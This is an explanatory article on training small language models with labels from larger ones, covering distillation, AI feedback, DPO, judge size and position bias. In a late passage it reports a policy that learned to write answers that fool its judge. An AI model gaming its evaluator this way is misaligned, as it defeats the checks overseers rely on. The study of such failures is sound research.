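# Training small AI models on labels from much larger ones: how strong-to-weak supervision works in alignment

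## Teachers, students and the three kinds of label

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Everything it has learned is stored in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The number of parameters ranges from under a billion in small models to hundreds of billions in large ones. Alignment, in the narrow sense used here, is the part of training meant to make a model do what its developers and users intend, such as following instructions without inventing facts or helping with something dangerous.

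That part of training needs examples or judgements of good behaviour, and for small models these now often come from a larger model. Researchers call the larger model the teacher and the small one the student. Strong-to-weak supervision is training in which the teacher is the more capable of the two. Much of its appeal is that it saves computing time. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a four-stage process for turning the largest models into assistants. Six smaller models skipped this process and learned directly from the large ones, using about a tenth of the computing time.

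### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model at that stage, into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the labels. They wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate their answers to about 13,000 of them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also ranked alternative answers from the models for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against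 a score. The model being trained, called the policy, wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts without human labels, and training pushed it towards answers the reward model scored highly.

This order is still in use. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data went into a model, lists supervised fine-tuning (imitation), preference training and reinforcement learning as the parts of a modern recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such recipe completely, since the researchers' employer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and code. The model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then went through two shorter stages for skills such as mathematics and handling long documents. Imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning followed, the last with many rewards that a program could check. For the 32-billion-parameter version,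 everything up to the imitation step took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The later steps took about nine days, including repeated runs to tune the settings.

A model can take over from people at each stage:

| Stage | Usual source of the signal | What a teacher can supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text that people wrote | Synthetic text, or probabilities for each next token |
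| Imitation | Answers that people wrote | Its own answers, with or without token probabilities |
| Preference training | People's choices between two answers | Its own choices between the same answers |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward model built on people's choices, or a checking program | A reward model built on its choices, or direct scores |

*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models from the French company Mistral that learned from several other models. A 24-billion-parameter model supplied token probabilities while students of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters pretrained, and Mistral Medium 3 supplied them during fine-tuning. A reward model then ranked pairs of the students' answers. For the versions that reason at length, a language model also graded answers against a checklist.

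Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, attribute the move away from human labellers to their expense and how much they disagree. OpenAI's contractors, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Preference training on a model's choices is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022 was an early version. In a later example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected responses for 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs from a pool of 23 open models, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Alibaba still used human preference data to train one of the reward models for its large Qwen3 models, so some human judgement may reach the small ones indirectly.

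### One prompt, three signals

Suppose the prompt is "Is it safe to mix bleach and vinegar?" There are three different things a teacher could contribute.

The teacher could write a demonstration, a complete answer for the student to imitate: "No. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which can injure your lungs."

It could give a preference label. The student writes two answers, one warning about toxic gas and the other explaining that both liquids are common cleaners and therefore fine together. The teacher, acting as labeller, marks the warning as better. The label carries very little information, one choice between two options, but it concerns text the student actually produces. (The two answers may also come from other models, as they did for Olmo 3.)

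The teacher could instead supply token probabilities. It might assign 0.90 to "No", 0.08 to "Never" and 0.02 to "Yes" as the first word of the reply, while an untrained student assigns them 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. (These figures are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens.) The student can then learn the whole distribution, including that "Never" is a reasonable opening and "Yes" is a bad one, which a demonstration beginning with "No" would not show.

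Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained why the spread of probabilities is useful. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of it being a carrot. Those ratios among wrong answers carry information about how the large model generalises, which a bare label doesn't include.

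The signals also differ in the access they require. Demonstrations and preference labels are text, so anyone who can send prompts to a model can collect them. Matching full token probabilities requires access to the probabilities the teacher computes for every possible next token, and the standard form also requires both models to use the same token vocabulary.

### How each signal becomes training

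Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the student does badly and that each update tries to reduce. For demonstrations, write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the teacher's answer, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the student assigns. The imitation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

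The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the training examples, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "No", a student that gave it a probability of 0.50 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 0.90 has a loss of 0.11. During training the student predicts each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own.

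Token probabilities call for a comparison between two whole distributions, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $a$ running over all possible next tokens,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a q(a)\,\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}$$

For each token, this compares the teacher's probability with the student's on a logarithmic scale, then averages the results, weighting each by the teacher's probability. The average is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For the bleach example it is about 0.45. Swapping the two models gives about 0.93, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the choice between the "forward" and "reverse" directions affects what a student learns. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large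 Language Models*, point out how close forward KL divergence is to imitation. If the teacher's full distribution replaces the single correct token in the imitation loss, minimising that loss is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence.

Preference labels take more work, because a choice between two answers does not say how good either is. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of choice from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of a labeller choosing one answer over another depends on the difference between their scores. If $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one, the reward model trains on

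$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the warning about gas scores two points above the reckless answer, the model predicts that a labeller will choose it 88% of the time, and the loss is small (0.13). If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change it.

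The policy then trains to earn high scores, but with a brake:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood after imitation, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so a policy that moves far enough from the reference model can get high scores that don't reflect the quality of its answers. The penalty also helps keep the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

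Their own contribution was a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution: take the reference model and multiply the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling factor is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. But the solution also works backwards, expressing the score of an answer through the policy's probability for it, and since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the troublesome factor cancels. What remains is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It gives each answer an implied score $s$, which measures how much more probable the student makes that answer than the reference model does:

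$$s(x,y) = \beta\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with this score in place of the reward model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss trains the student to make the winning answer more probable, relative to the losing one, than it was under the reference model. At the start, the student and the reference are the same model, so both implied scores are zero and the loss is 0.69, the value for a 50/50 guess. Pairs that the student ranks in the wrong order affect the update most. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

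None of these formulas has a term for who wrote the answer or made the choice, so a developer can replace a human contractor with a model without changing the algorithm. Training treats the labeller's errors the same way as its good judgement.

Current small models mix the signals freely. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter mathematics model that used all three. Its main teacher had only three billion parameters. The model first learned from that teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position in 5.5 million solutions. It was then trained with DPO on pairs of answers, in which the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model was always labelled as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, without a judge comparing them. Later, between runs of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, it went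 through short rounds of imitating larger models' solutions. The finished model scored 94% on AIME 2026, a hard American school competition, but that score alone doesn't show how much each signal contributed.

### Two senses of "strong"

That teacher was strong at mathematics but small by current standards. In this literature, "strong" covers both size and performance, and a larger model does not always perform better. On prompts of the kind OpenAI's customers sent, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A smaller model can also outperform a larger one through pretraining alone. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers of different sizes on different amounts of text. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model, after 300 billion tokens, predicted unseen text better than their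 8-billion-parameter model did after 10 billion (a perplexity of 10.2 against 12.8, where lower is better). *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) concludes from theory and small experiments that a simpler model can learn a more useful internal representation of a problem when data are scarce, so "weak" and "strong" should not be defined by expressive power alone.

Here, "stronger" means more capable at the task and "larger" means having more parameters. The difference matters because larger models generally cost more to run. If a teacher's quality depends on its performance rather than its size, a developer may be able to get a good teacher without paying for a large one.

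### Distillation and generalisation

Most of the literature calls the practice distillation, the term Hinton and colleagues used for moving what a large model has learned into a small one. Alibaba's report has a section headed "Strong-to-Weak Distillation", and *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses the phrase for passing capabilities from a larger teacher to a smaller student. The reverse, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) opened that literature with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which studies the arrangement as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

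The term "generalisation" refers to whether the student behaves as intended on prompts nobody labelled, which the term "distillation" leaves open. This is most of what matters for alignment, because any training set covers only a small fraction of what users will type. In an early experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using a large network's probabilities, and left out every example of the digit 3. After they corrected one setting, using the test results to choose the correction, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probability of a 3 that the large network assigned to images of other digits, since some 2s look like 3s.

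The evidence is mixed on whether language models generalize beyond their training data. InstructGPT followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although such prompts were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Limite 1B, which was trained almost entirely on mathematics, is less adaptable. It may misread a request outside mathematics or replace it with a mathematical task that looks similar. Song and Zheng warn, citing earlier work, that a student can closely copy the style of a teacher's answers without the competence behind them, and a test that rewards style would not detect this.

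The questions to settle are whether the method needs a large teacher or would work with a smaller one, and whether a small model can learn from a large one reliably enough to behave as intended on inputs the teacher didn't label.

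## How the size of the labelling model affects AI feedback

Of the three signals, a preference label is the easiest for a teacher to produce, because the teacher only has to recognise the better of two answers. If a small teacher can replace a large one for any of the signals, it is probably this one. The best-known early form of AI feedback was developed for a different purpose, to train a harmless assistant through self-improvement.

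### Constitutional AI: a large model judging its own kind

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to handle harmful requests without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, people guided the training through short written principles, 16 for each of two stages. One principle was to prefer what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Anthropic started with a model that it had trained with human feedback on helpfulness alone and that would go along with most requests.

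The first stage produces demonstrations. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The same model then criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. It criticises and rewrites four times for each of about 183,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests so that the new model stays useful.

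The second stage produced preference labels. The newly fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model compared them as options (A) and (B) under a principle, and the probabilities it gave to the two letters became the label. The feedback model was usually a pretrained model, but when the researchers wanted a chain of thought (written reasoning before the choice), they used the helpful model, which reasoned better in writing. They trained a single reward model on about 183,000 of these harmlessness labels and about 135,000 human labels on helpfulness, then used it to finish training the assistant with reinforcement learning.

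The researchers trained assistants of several sizes this way, but the paper concentrates on large ones. The sample answers, critiques and revisions in its appendix come from a single 52-billion-parameter model. The labels the researchers checked for calibration also came from a model of that size, and their main comparisons are between 52-billion-parameter policies.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports evidence that larger models are better at judging answers. Models of several sizes tried to pick the more helpful, honest or harmless answer in each of 438 pairs. Accuracy rose with size, and chain-of-thought reasoning raised it considerably further for the larger models. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The benefit of size was less clear when models criticised and revised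 answers. Small models wrote less harmful revisions if they criticised the answer first, while large ones did about as well without that step. Even the 52-billion-parameter model often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, although its revisions were generally an improvement.

Later pipelines used a labelling model much larger than the one being trained. For *Tulu 3* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The average ratings determined which answer was preferred in each pair used to train models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to judge answers for training an 8-billion-parameter model.

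### A large labeller for a small policy

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI feedback with human feedback and then varied the size of the labelling model. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, whose sizes they give only as Large, Small and Extra-Small. For the comparison, Large supplied the labels, and both the reward model and the policy started from Extra-Small. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

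The summarisation prompt began by defining a good summary in terms of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It then gave the post and two summaries, and asked the labeller to explain which was better. A second prompt repeated the first, added the labeller's explanation and ended with "Preferred Summary=". The researchers took the labeller's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to one. They then repeated the procedure with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two results.

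This produces a soft label, such as 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other, where a hard label would name only the winner. If $p$ is the labeller's averaged probability that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$, the reward model trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,p\log\sigma(r_1-r_2) + (1-p)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)\,\big]$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With $p = 0.6$ the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 0.4, so an unsure labeller teaches the reward model to keep the two scores close. Bai and colleagues also found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the labeller answered without a chain of thought. With one, the labeller became almost certain of every choice, and they got better results by forcing its probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%.

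Human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to those of a baseline with no preference training 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. In helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the AI-feedback policy in 50% of the summary comparisons and 52% of the dialogue comparisons, neither distinguishable from a tie. For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately. They rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the baseline.

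Some of the advantage over the baseline came from length, since both trained policies wrote longer summaries and raters tend to prefer those. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rates fell to 59% for AI feedback and 61% for human feedback.

### The same job for a small labeller

Lee and colleagues then compared labellers of different sizes on the summarisation task. PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78.0% of pairs, Small on 73.8% and Extra-Small on 62.7%. They had kept only pairs on which the human annotators were confident, so these are the easier cases. An earlier estimate of agreement between people on the full dataset was 73–77%. The large labeller was therefore roughly as reliable as a person, and the smallest was much closer to guessing.

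They nevertheless trained a policy on Extra-Small's labels, so the labeller and the policy were the same size. Raters preferred its summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large model's labels. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and after the adjustment for length, both rates were 59%.

The gap between the labellers was 15 points, but it shrank to three or less between the policies. It had already narrowed in the reward models. The one trained on the large model's labels predicted held-out human preferences correctly 74.2% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the one trained on Extra-Small's labels. These figures are only roughly comparable with the labellers' because the test pairs differ. But it makes sense that a reward model would be more reliable than a poor labeller, because it fits one scoring rule to many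 thousands of labels and some of the mistakes cancel out.

Labeller quality may still matter. Lee and colleagues report no direct comparison between the policies trained on the Large and Extra-Small labels, and comparing each with a weak baseline can hide a real difference. In another experiment, they trained two policies on labels from the same large model, using a different prompt for each. The labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time with one prompt and 78.0% with the other. The resulting policies beat the baseline 63% and 67% of the time. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. For this pair of policies, an improvement of about two points in label agreement made a noticeable difference to the summaries.

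### Scoring answers without a reward model

The same study tried leaving out the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the labeller reads a single answer during reinforcement learning and rates it from 1 to 10. The researchers took the probability of each possible rating as the next token and computed the average rating:

$$s(y\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the labeller gives a summary a 50% chance of a 7, 30% of an 8 and 20% of a 5, the score is the weighted average, 6.9. The researchers rescaled these scores to lie between −1 and 1 and used them as rewards.

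Having the labeller score the policy's answers directly, without a reward model, avoids a problem called staleness. As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like the older ones the reward model learned from. A general-purpose labeller hasn't been fitted to those older answers, but it has to run on every answer the policy writes during training. When a reward model is used, the labeller labels a fixed set of pairs once, so a very large labeller is more practical.

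To limit the cost, Lee and colleagues used Extra-Small for direct scoring. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those of a policy trained through a reward model on the same labeller's preferences 60% of the time (56% after adjusting for length). In helpful dialogue, the policy beat the baseline 66% of the time, even though the labeller was the same model the policy started from. The small labeller's judgement was evidently more useful than its 62.7% agreement suggested, and part of the loss came from training a reward model on its preferences instead of using its scores directly.

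### What a less accurate label is worth

Agreement rates are easier to interpret after working out how many labels each would require if the errors were random. Suppose a labeller is right with probability $a$ and otherwise picks the wrong answer, with no pattern to its mistakes. Suppose also that summaries which mention the main point of the post deserve to win 60% of the time. The labeller will pick them with probability

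$$0.6a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.5 + 0.1\,(2a-1)$$

The useful signal is the distance of the win rate from 50%. Random errors multiply that distance by $2a-1$, where $a$ is the labeller's accuracy, so the factor is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses. At 78% accuracy the factor is 0.56, and the summaries that mention the main point win 55.6% of the time. At 62.7% accuracy the factor is 0.254, and they win 52.5% of the time.

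Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a signal half as large takes four times as many. The number of labels needed is therefore proportional to $1/(2a-1)^2$. Compared with the 78% labeller, the 62.7% one needs

$$\left(\frac{0.56}{0.254}\right)^2 \approx 4.9$$

times as many labels to teach the same thing. For PaLM 2 Small, at 73.8%, the figure is about 1.4. (This treats the human labels as the truth, although people also disagree with one another.)

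One of these assumptions, that errors are random, does not hold. If they all held, a small labeller would be only a minor handicap, because a developer could collect five times as many labels from it, which might still cost less than using the large model.

### Errors that do not average out

Language models that compare two answers tend to favour either the first or the second position, whatever the answers contain. Lee and colleagues measured this position bias by asking for each judgement twice, with the answers swapped the second time. They counted how often the labeller chose the same position both times, which a labeller judging only the content would never do.

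| Labeller | Agreement with people | Same position chosen after swapping | Favoured position in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

When the order of the two summaries was swapped, the smallest model changed its choice on more than half the pairs, nearly always because it picked whichever summary came second. Repeating the question in the same order wouldn't help, because the model would probably make the same mistake.

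Averaging over both orders helps up to a point. Suppose the labeller gives summary A a probability of 0.30 when A comes first and 0.90 when it comes second. The labeller prefers whichever summary comes second, but the average of 0.60 still favours A. If the two probabilities were 0.10 and 0.90, the average would be 0.50 and the label would contain no information. Averaging can turn a wrong label into a weak or uninformative one, but it doesn't improve the labeller's ability to judge the summaries.

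A rough calculation suggests that position bias explains much of the small model's lower accuracy. If its averaged labels were no better than coin flips on the 56% of pairs where position decided its answer, they must have been right on about 79% of the others to reach 62.7% overall. The same reasoning gives about 84% for the large model on its consistent pairs. This narrows the gap between the models from 15 points to five, though the pairs that a small model labels consistently are probably the easy ones.

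Some developers now discard pairs on which the judge's verdicts are inconsistent. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes preference training for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The judge assessed 382 pairs twice, and the researchers kept the 307 on which its verdicts agreed. The same rule would discard more than half of PaLM 2 Extra-Small's labels.

The effect of uncorrected position bias depends on how the answers in each pair are ordered. If the order is shuffled, the bias acts much like random noise, so more labels are needed but the reward model isn't systematically biased. If the answers from one source always come second, a labeller that favours the second position will favour that source, and more labels will only reinforce that error in the reward model.

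Reordering the answers doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for long answers, because these depend on the answers themselves. The reward model can't distinguish a labeller's preference for length from a good reason to choose an answer, so the policy learns to write longer answers.

Some direct evidence also suggests that a labeller's errors are not random. If they were, sampling many explanations from the same labeller and averaging the resulting labels should make it more accurate. Bai and colleagues gained only a little from averaging five samples. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16, the labeller's agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the sampling. They suspect that the added randomness made the individual explanations worse.

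The direction of the errors can also change with the model. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several OpenAI models as judges of whether an AI agent had done its task properly. Adding the policy document that the agent was supposed to follow barely affected GPT-4.1 mini, but it made the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol too strict. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one of three questions that human annotators had also answered fell by 0.156, to 0.580. The study was about evaluation, but a judge used in training could make the same kind of error. A model trained by an overly strict judge would learn different habits from one trained by an overly lenient judge, even if the judges were equally accurate.

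### Judge size and the policy it trains

Research since Lee and colleagues' study has measured the trained policy more often, and most of it finds that judge size has a modest effect, with tiny differences among large judges. *Tulu 3* compared five judges by having each label the same 10,000 prompts, then training a policy with DPO on each set of labels. The policies' average scores on a dozen benchmarks ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B, almost six times the size of the 70B model, gave 57.2. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports that labels from a 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge produced a slightly better policy than GPT-4o's labels.

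These judges are all much larger than most small students. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used smaller models, training policies of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. During reinforcement learning, the judge directly scored each answer against a list of criteria for the question. In their standard set-up, the judge wrote a critique before deciding whether the answer met a criterion. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 20-billion-parameter one improved the policy in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

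The larger judge lost even that advantage when the prompt was changed so that the verdict came before the critique. It then produced the better policy in only three of the eight comparisons, while the smaller judge did so in four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, an inaccurate critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. The model that graded the finished policies came from the same family as the 20-billion-parameter judge, but any resulting bias would probably have favoured the larger judge.

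Training can also make up for size. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared labellers from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters after training each for the labelling task. Their average agreement with human labels rose only from 62.5% to 65.7%. By the calculation above, the smallest would need about 1.6 times as many labels as the largest, whereas the untrained PaLM 2 models differed by a factor of almost five. (Other researchers have tried a labeller as small as OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters.)

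Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, found no consistent relation between size and results at all. Their 8-billion-parameter policy also learned to write a list of criteria for each question, and a separate judge scored its answers against the list. They repeated the training with judges of five sizes:

| Judge's parameters | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Trained policy's average score |
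|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.1% | 67.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| 4 billion | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.0% |

On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge can pick out the better answers, the 14-billion-parameter judge was three times as accurate as the smallest one, but the policy it trained scored only about one point higher. Li and colleagues explain that the criteria give the judge most of what it needs to assess an answer. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the criteria might state that the area should be 144, so the judge only has to look for that number. If so, the 8-billion-parameter model is supplying much of the judgement through the criteria, and the result doesn't show that a 0.6-billion-parameter model can assess answers by itself. The policies' scores are also close enough that some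 of the differences may be chance.

Speed also affects the choice of judge, because a larger one slows training. *RANGER* (2026) describes an agent that learned to search a network of facts, with a language model judging whether the information the agent found supported the answer. The researchers tried judges of 8, 24 and 128 billion parameters and made the 24-billion-parameter one their standard, as a good balance between search quality and the computing required. The agent was not a chat model, and the best judge size may well be different for conversation.

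A developer can't choose a judge on its agreement with people or with a larger model alone. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to copy the scores of a 120-billion-parameter model. Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the large model only slightly more than those that didn't. Yet the large model rated a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge far above one trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason, partly because the first policy had learned to write answers that fool judges. When Lee and colleagues compared two labelling prompts, people preferred the policy trained with the reward model that matched human preferences less often (74.2% against 77.9%). They concluded that the way to assess a reward model is to train a policy with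 it and have people evaluate the results.

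## Whether to copy the teacher's answers or learn from its judgements

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, which is one reason developers collect preference labels. This may not hold for language models, which Sharma and colleagues, in their critique of AI feedback, describe as often better at writing answers than at judging them. Judging may also take more computation than writing an answer, because the model has to read two complete answers as well as the prompt. A developer with access to a large model therefore has a real choice between training the student to copy the model's answers and training it on the model's judgements.

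Many open pipelines of the time used both methods, but took the demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and the preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. If a student improved during preference training, the cause might have been the method, or it might have been that the student was learning from a better model for the first time.

### Separating the teacher from the critic

To find out which, Sharma and colleagues gave the large models three roles. The teacher writes demonstrations, the critic labels preferences and the evaluator judges the finished student. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude each served as teacher, and GPT-4 and Claude also served as critic. The students were publicly downloadable pretrained models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

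The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Sharma and colleagues kept about 46,000 single-question conversations, which already had answers from GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. They then compared a student that imitated a teacher's answers to all the prompts with another that imitated answers to 10% of them and was trained on preferences, using DPO, for the other 90%. They kept the second student's imitation stage short because Llama 7B had improved quickly with the first demonstrations and very little after that.

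Each preference pair contained one answer from the student and one from the teacher. Usually both answers come from the student, but mixed pairs produced better students, so the researchers used them to give AI feedback its best chance of performing well.

The students' scores come from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, an evaluator chooses between the student's answer and one from an older version of GPT-3, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the student wins. The evaluator was always the same model as the critic and used the same prompt.

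When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, preference training improved almost every student, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. But for every base model and both critics (the models that judged the students' answers), students trained only to imitate the critic's own answers did as well or better. When the critic also wrote the demonstrations for the full pipeline of imitation followed by preference training, the preference stage added little or nothing. With Claude in both roles, Llama 7B did worse after the full pipeline than after only imitating Claude's answers to every prompt.

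AI feedback therefore helped mainly when the critic was better than the teacher. Much of its apparent benefit came from the student catching up with GPT-4, which training on GPT-4's demonstrations could also have achieved.

### Two explanations

The exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less than the others from GPT-4's feedback. Either its answers were too poor to make informative pairs, or the model itself could not make good use of preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested this by swapping preference data between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, after both had imitated GPT-3.5. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons when trained on pairs containing its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral 7B won 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Each change is about the size of its statistical error, while the gap between the two models was 23.5 points with either dataset. The base model mattered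 far more than whose answers it learned from. (If these pairs followed the study's usual design, though, half the answers came from the teacher and did not change in the swap.)

The second explanation is that a weak student produces too few good answers for feedback to reinforce. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a bandit problem, a simplified learning task in which a policy chooses one action from a fixed list and receives a reward. Their problem had 100 actions, each representing a possible answer and ranked by true reward. The teacher's choices clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th.

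To simulate imitation, the researchers fitted a policy to 500,000 of the teacher's actions. To simulate AI feedback, they drew 500,000 pairs of actions from the student, labelled them using the true reward, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the labels. The critic in this simulation therefore knew exactly how good each action was. They then calculated the best policy directly, using the same solution that underlies DPO:

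$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\,\exp\big(r(a)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi_s(a)$ is the student's original probability of choosing action $a$, $r(a)$ is the learned reward, and $\beta$ was 0.1. The resulting policy was better than the original student but earned much less on average than the imitation policy, even though the imitation policy's choices were more scattered.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the student's choices form a bell curve centred on action 40, with a standard deviation of 10, and the reward rises evenly from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best, or 0.01 per action. Multiplying the curve by the exponential moves its centre by the variance times the slope, divided by $\beta$:

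$$\frac{10^2 \times 0.01}{0.1} = 10$$

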